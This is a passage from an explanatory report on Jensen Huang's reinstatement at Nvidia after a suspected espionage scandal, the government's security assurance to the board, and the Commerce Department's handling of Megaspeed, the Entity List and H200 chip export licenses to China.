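| Unnamed top officials | Told the board that Huang faced no charges and was not a security risk | Anonymous (ABC News) |

### What the Justice Department had examined

Reuters published the fullest account of the basis for the assurance on November 25, two days after the reinstatement. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang before Trump pushed for his return. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Blanche relied on evidence from the department's investigations of Megaspeed and of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors suspect both Nvidia customers of smuggling advanced chips to China.

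Two of Reuters' sources said those investigations had found no evidence that Huang was acting as an agent of China or had knowingly transferred sensitive chip technology or information there. They said Nvidia was not a target and had cooperated by providing documents, interviews and other data. They also said the conclusion could change as the investigations continue.

This evidence has some weight, because investigators trying to find out how a customer obtained billions of dollars of restricted chips will want to know who at Nvidia approved the sales and what those people knew. If Huang had told his staff to ignore signs of diversion, the company's emails or its employees might well have revealed it.

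But the investigators were looking into the customers, and much of their information about Nvidia came from Nvidia. The company's files probably wouldn't show what Jensen Huang said to Alice Huang in private. His messages may not help much either, because he told House investigators that he routinely deletes them.

It is also unclear whether anyone from the government questioned Huang. When reporters raised the question, Blanche did not say, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026). Curlee (2026), a commentator writing on Substack, says Huang testified that the FBI never questioned him and that Nvidia, rather than the FBI, has his phone and laptop. If that is right, the government reassured the board without taking two of the most obvious steps, questioning Huang and collecting his devices.

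Prosecutors can also closely examine the conduct of a company that is "not a target", because they normally use "target" for someone they already have substantial evidence against and expect to charge. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* that the Justice Department was investigating what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's alleged smuggling.

Blanche has said less in public than in his reported advice to Trump. Soon after Huang's resignation, he said the FBI was "looking into" reports of the affair with a suspected spy. At a press conference on November 24, he repeatedly declined to explain how the administration had decided that Huang was not a threat, but he said he had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia and had no reason to call it "anything other than a good corporate citizen".

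Vance told reporters in Ohio the next day that officials from the Justice Department and the national security agencies had told him Huang "was under no investigation". He also said he had seen no evidence of a crime and did not think Huang would need a pardon.

Vance's explanation is hard to reconcile with Trump's "very thorough investigation". Trump may have meant the investigations into Megaspeed and Super Micro, in which case the two statements could both be true. But Vance's point offers little reassurance, because the lack of an investigation into Huang does not clear him.

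### Why "no evidence of a crime" is not "no security risk"

Prosecutors must prove to a jury what someone has already done and, for most serious espionage and export offenses, what the person knew or intended. Security officials consider what could go wrong, so they can decide that an honest person is a risk because a foreign service has a way to reach or pressure him.

Jensen Huang could therefore have exposed Nvidia's secrets without breaking any law, for instance by leaving his phone where Alice Huang could look through it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes one exchange as revealing that Alice Huang could have had access to his devices while he was in China. The exchange does not show that she used them, and he denies passing on secrets. But a criminal investigation of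 Megaspeed could easily miss this kind of possibility.

Reuters reported that there had been no counterintelligence investigation of Jensen Huang. Such an investigation aims to detect and stop a foreign intelligence service's work, whether or not anyone ends up in court. Two people familiar with the intelligence work said that US spy agencies had gathered information on Alice Huang but had found nothing that would justify a counterintelligence investigation of Jensen Huang.

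The best argument for the administration's position is probably that American officials had some chance of noticing if Alice Huang had been sending valuable secrets from Jensen Huang to Beijing. They had her under surveillance, according to *The New York Times*. Their chance of noticing depends on how much of her communication they could see, which is not public. Trump has said that his view of Huang rests on "information I have, which is a lot of information", according to CNA's *Trump insists Nvidia CEO not a security threat* (2026), and a president does see intelligence that nobody outside the government can check.

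The people who described Blanche's reasoning to Reuters said that investigations with other purposes had found no evidence against Huang. They did not mention any secret evidence in his favor. Experts told Reuters that officials had bypassed the usual counterintelligence procedures. Steve Cash, a former CIA employee who leads The Steady State, a group of retired security officials, called the lack of a reported formal investigation "alarming, if unsurprising".

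The administration has repeatedly responded to questions about risk by discussing whether there was a crime. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on November 30 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Trump told Fox News on December 4 that he had seen nothing criminal in Huang's Senate testimony, and that he was judging largely from the hearing. Neither remark addresses Cramer's worry about extortion or Himes's question about what Huang told Alice Huang.

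### Huang's security clearance

The government formally judges whether someone can be trusted with secrets when it decides whether he should hold a security clearance. Federal clearance guidelines list foreign influence and sexual behavior among the possible concerns. Under those guidelines, officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can be denied without having committed a crime.

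Huang had a clearance before the scandal, and CBS News reported on November 25, citing sources, that he still had it. On December 1 he told House investigators that he had no idea what type of clearance he held, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

A later report replaced the first. Three sources told CBS News that Huang's security clearance ended when he resigned and that the government had not restored it as of December 4 (*Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*, 2026).

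Huang's clearance lapsed when he resigned because a clearance depends on having a job that requires it, so the lapse implies no judgment about him. Eleven days is also a short time for the government to restore a clearance, and Huang can run Nvidia without one. But the lapse lets officials review him under stricter rules than Blanche applied. If they refuse to restore the clearance, their decision will be hard to reconcile with what the board heard. Restoring it after a proper review would give Cornyn a much better answer than he has now.

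### The missing defensive briefing

Huang has answered Cornyn's question about the FBI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he testified on December 1 that nobody had given him a defensive briefing.

A law enforcement official told Reuters that the FBI had given Nvidia's leadership at least two defensive briefings on Chinese espionage tactics. Huang may not have attended them, or may not have thought they were meant for him. Such general warnings are very different from telling an executive that the government suspects a woman he is seeing.

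The timing makes the lack of a personal warning harder to understand. If Rubio briefed Trump in May, senior officials knew about the relationship at least five months before the newspapers reported it. They could have told Huang in that time, and he might then have ended the affair or been more careful about what he said.

The officials may have had good reasons not to give a warning. Jensen Huang would have learned from it that the government was watching Alice Huang, and he might have told her. Investigators often keep quiet to learn more about a suspected spy's contacts. The officials may also have wanted to find out first whether he was helping her. No official has publicly explained the decision.

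The answer also affects how much blame Huang deserves. If nobody warned him, he could have been careless without knowing he was dealing with a suspected spy. Moolenaar and Mast still accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security when they released his testimony. The lack of a warning wouldn't make the assurance more reliable, though, because an executive who suspects nothing is more likely to reveal something by accident.

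### What the assurance did for the directors

Nvidia's directors had a personal reason to want the government's opinion. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado who specializes in corporate governance, told Rogelberg that if the directors had not pushed Huang out in November, they could have faced liability for failing to oversee the company or for going along with securities fraud.

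Shareholders rarely win claims over poor oversight. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, they must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring clear signs that the company was breaking the law. After the newspaper reports about Alice Huang and Megaspeed, Nvidia's directors could not plausibly claim to have seen no such signs. The fraud claim would depend on what Nvidia told investors. If the company denied that its chips were reaching China while directors knew otherwise, those who let the denial stand could be liable.

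A government assurance helps with both, because both depend heavily on what the directors knew and believed. The directors can now say that they asked the administration about the danger and that it told them there was none. Lipton thought this was decisive, saying that Huang's return became "inevitable" once the board was no longer legally vulnerable.

That probably overstates the protection. The assurance gives directors useful evidence for their defense, but not immunity. Rogelberg suggested that Trump was referring to a guarantee exempting the board from liability, but he did not say that in the remarks she quoted, and he could not grant such a guarantee. Shareholders can still sue. The Associated Press reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating Nvidia in connection with the affair. Federal officials cannot call off a state investigation, and a later administration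 could disagree with Blanche.

The board still had a reasonable case for relying on the officials' reassurance. A board cannot tap phones or recruit informants in Beijing. If the president, the vice president and the attorney general all see no danger, ten directors are in a weak position to contradict them. Courts generally respect business decisions that directors make in good faith and with adequate information, even when they turn out badly.

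The strength of that argument depends on which part of the assurance the directors relied on. Blanche was the right person to ask whether Huang faced charges, and the board could reasonably take his word. It had less reason to accept a promise about future risk from a president who had publicly called for Huang's return that day. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, but it refers to experts the company has chosen with reasonable care. Officials who contact a board to argue for an outcome do not fit that description well.

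The directors could also have waited for findings from Joon Kim's team, which they had hired less than two weeks earlier to investigate the security concerns. Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University's business school, told the Associated Press that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. Peter Cohan of Babson College said the board should have heard Trump out and kept looking for a new chief executive. He thinks giving in endangers Nvidia because Huang has learned that he can do whatever he wants.

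### The unanswered parts of Warren's question

Warren asked which officials gave the input, but the list is still incomplete. Trump told CNBC he would "rather not say" whom he spoke to. The anonymous sources who described the assurance to ABC News mentioned top officials but did not name them. Vance said "national security officials" had advised him as well as the Justice Department, but he did not name their agencies. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, did not respond to Reuters. If neither contributed, the board got its security opinion mainly from politicians and a prosecutor.

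She also asked what the input was. The public has only Trump's summary and a few anonymous descriptions of the assurance, not its text. It is also unclear whether officials told the directors that the Justice Department had not investigated Huang and that Blanche's conclusion could change. The board would have had trouble justifying the words "no national security risk" if it knew both facts, and could fairly complain that the administration had misled it if it knew neither.

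Blanche gave his advice over the weekend of November 21 and 22. Huang did not give a date for Vance's call in the exchange with Warner that Ewall-Wice reported. If Vance offered the assurance before he heard from Blanche, it was not based on Blanche's advice.

Huang's records may not settle much of this. He testified that he usually went somewhere private when Trump called, rarely texted him and never emailed him. He could not recall whether he had deleted messages exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, according to Mollman.

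The directors are better witnesses, since they took part in the meeting and boards normally keep minutes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, has called for them to testify publicly along with Huang.

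## Did the Commerce Department knowingly let China get restricted chips through Megaspeed?

The most serious accusation against the Commerce Department came from a Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on November 22, the day before Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, he suggested that the department had knowingly let China get around the export controls.

Kennedy stressed that he was describing how things looked, saying it "appears" that Commerce "has allowed the Communist Party of China to circumvent our export controls". He offered one alternative, that "they didn't know what they were doing", but rejected it because he did not think the officials were incompetent. "It appears that they knowingly allowed this to happen," he said. Mollman notes in *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'* that he presented no specific evidence in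 the interview.

He reached his conclusion by elimination, which works only if incompetence and complicity are the only possible explanations. Officials may also have held back because prosecutors asked them to, because departments disagreed, or because the president was negotiating with China.

Kennedy sounded less certain on CNN on December 6, three days after he had questioned Huang in the Senate. He said Commerce had been "leaking like a sieve" and that a "massive" number of Nvidia chips had reached China, according to *GOP Senator Warns of Worrying Leaks to Hostile Nation* (Francis, 2026). He added, "I hope I'm wrong," and invited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to correct him. Leaks are usually accidents, so these remarks suggest incompetence, an explanation he had ruled out two weeks earlier. But he also asked why the department had chosen to "allow these chips to get into China",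 in a clip quoted in *MAGA Senator Has Sharp Words for Howard Lutnick* (reinheitsgebot, 2026).

He also said that if Commerce could not or would not enforce the export controls, perhaps Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio should do it. Lutnick is due to testify later in December.

### Three meanings of "knowingly"

Kennedy's word could mean that officials knew of suspicions about Megaspeed and did too little about them. To show this, investigators would need to establish which officials received which warnings and what they did next.

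The claim could also mean that officials knew chips were moving illegally to China. To know that, they would have needed something like an inspection report, an intelligence assessment or an internal message describing the diversion. The diversion would also have to have happened, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips.

Or it could mean that officials wanted China to have the chips. An order to drop the case for that reason would be strong evidence, as would credible testimony from someone who heard officials give that reason.

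Under the export regulations, an exporter's "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts. A chip seller who ignores obvious warning signs can therefore break the law without ever seeing proof. Although this definition applies to exporters, it is also a fair standard for the officials who police them.

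### What Commerce knew, and when

Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, according to a November 17 joint statement by Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited the company with Singaporean police. They carried out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether a buyer is using controlled goods as it said it would, and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

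So Commerce did not ignore Megaspeed. But the two departments did not say what the agents found, which is probably the most important missing fact about what Commerce knew. If the agents accounted for all the chips, officials had some reason to doubt the suspicions, but if chips were missing, they knew of a serious problem 17 months before they blacklisted the company.

The dates also complicate Kennedy's comparison of Lutnick with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under President Biden, whom he called "very tough" on advanced chips. Megaspeed began its $4.8 billion of purchases in June 2024, when Raimondo was in charge, and Lutnick did not take office until February 2025. If Nvidia kept to its no-sell list, Megaspeed bought nearly all of those chips in about a year.

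Senator Tom Cotton's October 13, 2025 letter to Lutnick gives a rough idea of the split. Citing a *New York Times* investigation, Cotton (2025) wrote that Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales "last year". If he meant the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, when those sales came to about $115 billion, Megaspeed's share was roughly $2 billion, and it made around two-fifths of its purchases before Lutnick arrived. But Raimondo's department also opened the investigation into Megaspeed.

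Cotton's letter shows that much about Megaspeed was public by then. He described the company as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. He wrote that Megaspeed's chips had taken a complicated route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty. US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center.

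The boxed chips in Malaysia are suggestive but prove little. They had not gone to China, at least not yet. Still, a company that spends heavily on scarce chips normally wants to use them quickly, and uninstalled chips are easy to ship elsewhere. But the delay could be innocent, because data centers often wait for power or cooling equipment.

Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, including any suspicious ties to American chip companies. Commerce had already been looking into the company for at least nine months, which Cotton either did not know or could not mention. Lutnick had a written warning from a senior Republican 13 months before his department blacklisted Megaspeed.

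By the spring of 2026, the suspicions had grown to include espionage. In a November 11 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked the administration to preserve its records. They referred to a memorandum on the suspected Chinese intelligence operation, which reportedly circulated among senior officials before Trump's May visit to China. They also cited reports that officials at the White House, the State Department and Commerce knew of concerns about Megaspeed but did not act to stop the "continued flow" of chips to it or related companies.

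That last claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The senators could still be right if Megaspeed kept buying Nvidia chips from other sellers, or if related companies bought them. Neither the senators nor the administration has published figures for purchases after that date.

### How the case moved to the Justice Department

On November 9, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce's inquiry had halted after Nvidia intervened, and Bloomberg published a similar story the same day. Warren and Coons wrote in their letter that Commerce had reportedly transferred the investigation to the Justice Department, and that it changed after Nvidia's representatives communicated with Commerce officials.

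They asked in particular for records of August 2025 correspondence between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and of a reported call from Teter to Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive.

Commerce paused its inquiry after a request from the Justice Department, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors routinely ask regulators to wait, because two agencies that question the same witnesses can end up with conflicting statements, which defense lawyers exploit. A criminal case is a greater threat to Megaspeed than a Commerce penalty. The word "halted" is misleading if it suggests that the government stopped investigating.

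Both accounts could be true. If prosecutors asked for the case before August 2025, Nvidia's correspondence with Kessler that month cannot have caused the transfer, but if they asked soon afterwards, the suspicion that Nvidia influenced the decision becomes more serious. The joint statement places the transfer after the June inspection but gives no date.

The departments said they were issuing the statement partly to correct inaccurate reporting. They did not identify the errors, mention Nvidia's contacts with Kessler or explain why Megaspeed was still not on the blacklist. They praised Lutnick, calling the investigation "the result of the excellent work" of his department.

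Nvidia was entitled to talk to Commerce about a customer. It would be improper if Teter asked Kessler to be lenient with Megaspeed and Kessler agreed. The correspondence might show whether that happened.

### Who decides what goes on the Entity List

Commerce did not need criminal charges or a conviction to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. It had not done so as of November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

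Bessent publicly blamed Commerce. He told CNBC on November 13 that Treasury, State, the US Trade Representative and the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) "were in favor of putting Megaspeed on the entity list for months". "But Commerce has the pen," he added, and said reporters would have to ask Commerce about its internal processes.

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency group chaired by Commerce, decides who goes on the list. Its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the regulation that governs its decisions. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. These voting rules were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation.

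The table sets these voting rules beside Bessent's account of what the departments wanted.

| Department | Vote on adding a company | Position on Megaspeed, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Yes, and chairs the committee | Had "the pen"; he referred questions to it |
| State | Yes | In favor |
| Defense (War) | Yes | In favor |
| Energy | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Treasury | Only "where appropriate" | In favor |
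| US Trade Representative | No | In favor |

Commerce could not have blocked the blacklisting of Megaspeed with its own vote. If Treasury took part, State, War and Treasury had three of the five votes, enough to blacklist the company even if Commerce and Energy both objected. If Treasury did not take part, State and War had two of the four votes and also needed Energy's.

The other departments did not have to wait for Commerce to suggest it, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its guidance for exporters that any member agency can recommend a change to the list at any time. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president.

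Bessent still has a point, because BIS writes the rule that puts a company on the list and sends it for publication. Its agents also had the evidence from the inspection in Singapore. The committee normally has 30 days to vote once its chair circulates a proposal, so a reluctant chair could delay a listing by not circulating one. Other departments might also defer to Commerce when it says that a listing would disrupt an investigation.

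But those practical advantages do not amount to a veto. If three departments had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, their leaders could have forced a vote or gone to Trump. In the remarks that Mollman quoted, Bessent did not say whether any of them had formally proposed the listing or whether the committee had voted. Responsibility for the delay is therefore probably more widely shared than he implied, and some of it may belong to the departments he was defending.

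Axios and CNN reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on November 5. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that no such confrontation happened. When CNBC asked Bessent on November 20 whether he and Lutnick disagreed over chip exports to China, he replied that "we're all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Trump said the same day that he still had confidence in Lutnick.

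Whether the two men argued in that room matters little, because Bessent has said on the record, more than once, that Treasury and other departments pushed for the listing, and the denial covers only the argument. But Bessent also has reasons to blame others: he was speaking after the scandal broke, when every department wanted to look tough on Megaspeed, and he and Lutnick are reportedly rivals. The committee's records would be better evidence than either man's account.

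### The blacklisting on November 23

Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, the same day Huang got his job back. Revell (2026) reported the move late that afternoon in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. By default, officials will refuse licenses to send these companies goods covered by US export rules. Reporters identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary, and the other six are affiliates of Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

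Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Megaspeed says it is a legitimate business and complies with US law. It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business, and that no verifiable evidence supports those reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country was still investigating Megaspeed and did not want companies to use Singapore as "a conduit" for evading American controls.

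A listing does not establish that a company did anything wrong. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American security interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) spelled out this standard in an earlier Entity List rule. For Megaspeed and the other six companies, Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not accuse them of having diverted anything.

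That low standard makes the delay harder to defend. Commerce detected suspicious activity in 2024 and was concerned enough to send agents to Singapore in June 2025. Unless those agents found everything in order, it is hard to see why the evidence would have been too weak then but strong enough in November 2026. The departments have not said they found anything new in between.

The best defense of Commerce's delay is that blacklisting Megaspeed earlier could have harmed the criminal investigation by alerting the company, but this is less convincing because Megaspeed already knew about the government's interest. BIS agents had inspected its premises and questioned its chief executive, and *The New York Times* had reported the suspicions in October 2025. The Justice Department was still investigating when Commerce finally acted, so an open criminal case did not make a listing impossible. Prosecutors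 might have had other reasons to ask for a delay, such as protecting an informant, but nobody has said publicly that they did.

It is less clear how much harm the delay did. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before, and sending advanced chips on to China without a license was illegal whether or not Megaspeed was on the Commerce Department's list. But a Commerce listing also restricts resellers, server makers and anyone else who ships American chips, while Nvidia's no-sell list restricts only Nvidia. The delay therefore left Megaspeed free to look for other suppliers for 17 months.

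Some in Congress were asking about this before the listing. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

### The loophole for remote access

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them. Until November 2026, US rules generally let them remotely use chips that a data center in Malaysia or Singapore had bought legally, and Megaspeed had Chinese customers that used its chips this way.

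Remote access is the clearest case of Commerce knowingly letting Chinese companies benefit from restricted chips, because its officials wrote the rules and knew that they mostly covered the physical movement of chips. Both the Biden and Trump administrations left the gap open, so it is weak evidence about Lutnick in particular. If Kennedy meant remote access when he said that China had circumvented the controls, he was describing a weakness in the rules that China could exploit without any official overlooking a crime.

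Commerce moved to close the gap on November 19, four days before it blacklisted Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced AI chips if they know the receiving data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Officials will decide applications case by case. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chips.

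Exporters and data centers must also check their customers carefully, including who owns or controls them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because Commerce does not consider them the same kind of threat.

The rule also requires a license for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. All seven companies on the November 23 list are in three of those countries. If this requirement had existed in June 2024, Nvidia would have needed the government's permission for its sales to Megaspeed in Singapore, and officials could have asked, before the chips left, who the final users were.

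The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, in January 2025, might have done something similar by imposing a worldwide license requirement on advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and Commerce never enforced it. That same month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. So the department gave up a way to screen shipments to Southeast Asia while investigating a suspected smuggling route there, and it took 18 months to replace the rule.

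This was a policy decision that Commerce announced openly, and the Biden rule covered much of the world, though the decision looks careless in hindsight. It came too late to affect most of Megaspeed's direct purchases, because Nvidia cut the company off a month later.

Bessent said on November 22 that the remote access rule "may be more important" than blacklisting Megaspeed. He is probably right in the long run, because the owners of a blacklisted company can set up a new one, while the rule covers any data center that serves Chinese customers on a large scale. The rule will still depend on exporters asking hard questions and on BIS checking the answers.

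### Knowledge of diversion and intent

The public record supports the mildest reading of Kennedy's accusation. Commerce knew of serious suspicions about Megaspeed and investigated the company, but left it off the Entity List for far longer than the legal standard seems to have required.

The evidence that officials knew chips were going from Megaspeed to China is much weaker. The suspicious activity, unopened boxes and nearly empty offices were good reasons to suspect it, but they do not show where any chip ended up. The wording of the November 23 rule slightly supports the department, because if Commerce had proof that Megaspeed had already diverted chips, it could have cited past involvement, a stronger legal ground. But it might have avoided that ground to keep evidence secret for prosecutors.

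Kennedy's claim about a "massive" number of chips may be true even if Megaspeed is innocent. The Justice Department says that under Trump it has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Cotton cited an estimate that smugglers sold a billion dollars' worth of restricted chips in China in three months of 2025. Smugglers were therefore using other routes, and the Commerce Department could have failed to stop them without knowing about each one.

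No public evidence shows that officials wanted China to get chips illegally. Lutnick has argued for selling some American technology abroad. In July 2025, he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", but he was talking about legal sales and said the United States should keep its most advanced chips. Smuggling advanced chips through Megaspeed would have undermined that policy, because China would get the best hardware and Washington would lose control over who used it.

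The prosecutions are also evidence that Commerce did not deliberately help smugglers, although the Justice Department brought the cases. Commerce has pointed to its record penalties for export violations, which the two departments say are 18 times as high as under Biden. A few large settlements can account for most of such an increase, so it is weak evidence about how Commerce treated Megaspeed.

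Officials could have delayed the blacklisting on purpose without wanting China to have the chips. Trump met Xi Jinping in May, September and November 2026, and blacklisting a company with ties to Alibaba might have complicated the talks. Warren and Coons asked for records of what officials said about export controls before those meetings. If the records show that someone delayed the listing for diplomatic reasons, Kennedy would be right that Commerce acted knowingly, but someone above Lutnick may have made the decision.

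Nvidia's role is also unsettled. Bessent told CBS on November 22 that the administration was still waiting for the company to answer questions about its compliance with export controls, and that investigators wanted to know how far up the company any failures went.

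## Who approved the legal sales of Nvidia chips to China?

On November 23, Don Bacon called on Congress to find out who had approved sales of high-end chips to China, a question about lawful trade. The suspected diversion through Megaspeed, which the company denies, is a separate matter because it would have happened without government approval. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell one of its stronger chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then granted the licenses. It is much less clear which officials backed each buyer.

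Bacon also objected that giving China America's best technology contradicts the goal of beating it in AI, the Associated Press reported. But the licenses did not cover Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin lines, which the company still may not sell to China.

### From the H20 to the H200

After the Biden administration restricted AI chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The last of these was the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on television by talking about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licenses, Nvidia would give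 the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Trump announced on Truth Social on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge. The H200 has roughly six times the rated computing performance of the H20. Trump had discussed the idea with advisers for weeks, and said Xi Jinping had responded favorably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Huang had lobbied for the decision for months.

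BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Until then, officials had in effect presumed they would refuse licenses for such chips. Under the new rule, they consider each application separately if the seller shows that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said at the time that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

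The Commerce Department now defends its licensing by citing the "significant additional national security-related requirements" in this rule. The rule did add requirements, but overall it made approval easier, because officials had previously presumed that applications should be denied.

The government collects the 25% surcharge as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's H200s come from a factory in Taiwan and must enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before they can go to China. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal called this an "unconstitutional export tax system" in a November 12 letter to Lutnick (published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026)). Routing the chips through the United States also serves a security purpose, because they must be tested there, but that purpose does not require a tariff.

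Wyden and Neal also wrote that Trump had reportedly learned of Huang's relationship with Alice Huang in the fall of 2025, before he allowed the sales. *The New York Times* reported that Rubio briefed Trump in May 2026, five months after the decision. Trump may have heard something informally before that briefing. If he had heard by December, he granted a major request from an executive he had reason to think China was targeting. If he first heard in May, he could not have considered the relationship when he made the decision, but he could still have stopped the shipments, which had not yet begun.

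### How an application moves through the government

On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's post, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS had not yet changed its rule.

An application like this one goes to BIS and describes the product, the quantity, the buyer and any intermediaries. Under President Clinton's 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to refer it to the departments of Defense (now the War Department), State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approving it, refusing it or attaching conditions. If the departments agree, BIS acts on their recommendation.

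If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, hears the other departments and then decides. A department that loses can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which votes, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

Commerce therefore has more power over licenses than over the Entity List, where a majority of departments can outvote it from the start. But it cannot ignore a determined objection from another department. An objection to the H200 sales would probably have failed, because the final appeal is to Trump, who had already announced them. Treasury, which pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, has no regular role in these reviews.

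In early March, officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By May 11, BIS had approved exactly 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, about a sixth of the number in the December application.

### The records that Mast released

The public knows these numbers because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS licensing records on November 19, 2026. License applications are normally confidential because they contain companies' business plans. Mast used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, explains that Commerce must hand over licensing information when the chair or ranking member of a responsible committee asks for it.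 The act also lets the committee publish that information if it finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest.

Accounts differ slightly on who authorized the release. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) attributes it to the chairman's own authority, while Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports a committee vote. By law, the full committee makes the national-interest finding, so a vote would have been the normal step.

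Companies asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip, the MI325X, from its American rival AMD. The four AMD approvals that EconoTimes listed add up to 300,000, which leaves almost 580,000 for Nvidia. The table combines each company with its subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | On the Pentagon's list, according to the committee |
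|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | Yes |
| Baidu, a search company | 43,000 | None listed | Yes |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | None listed | Yes |
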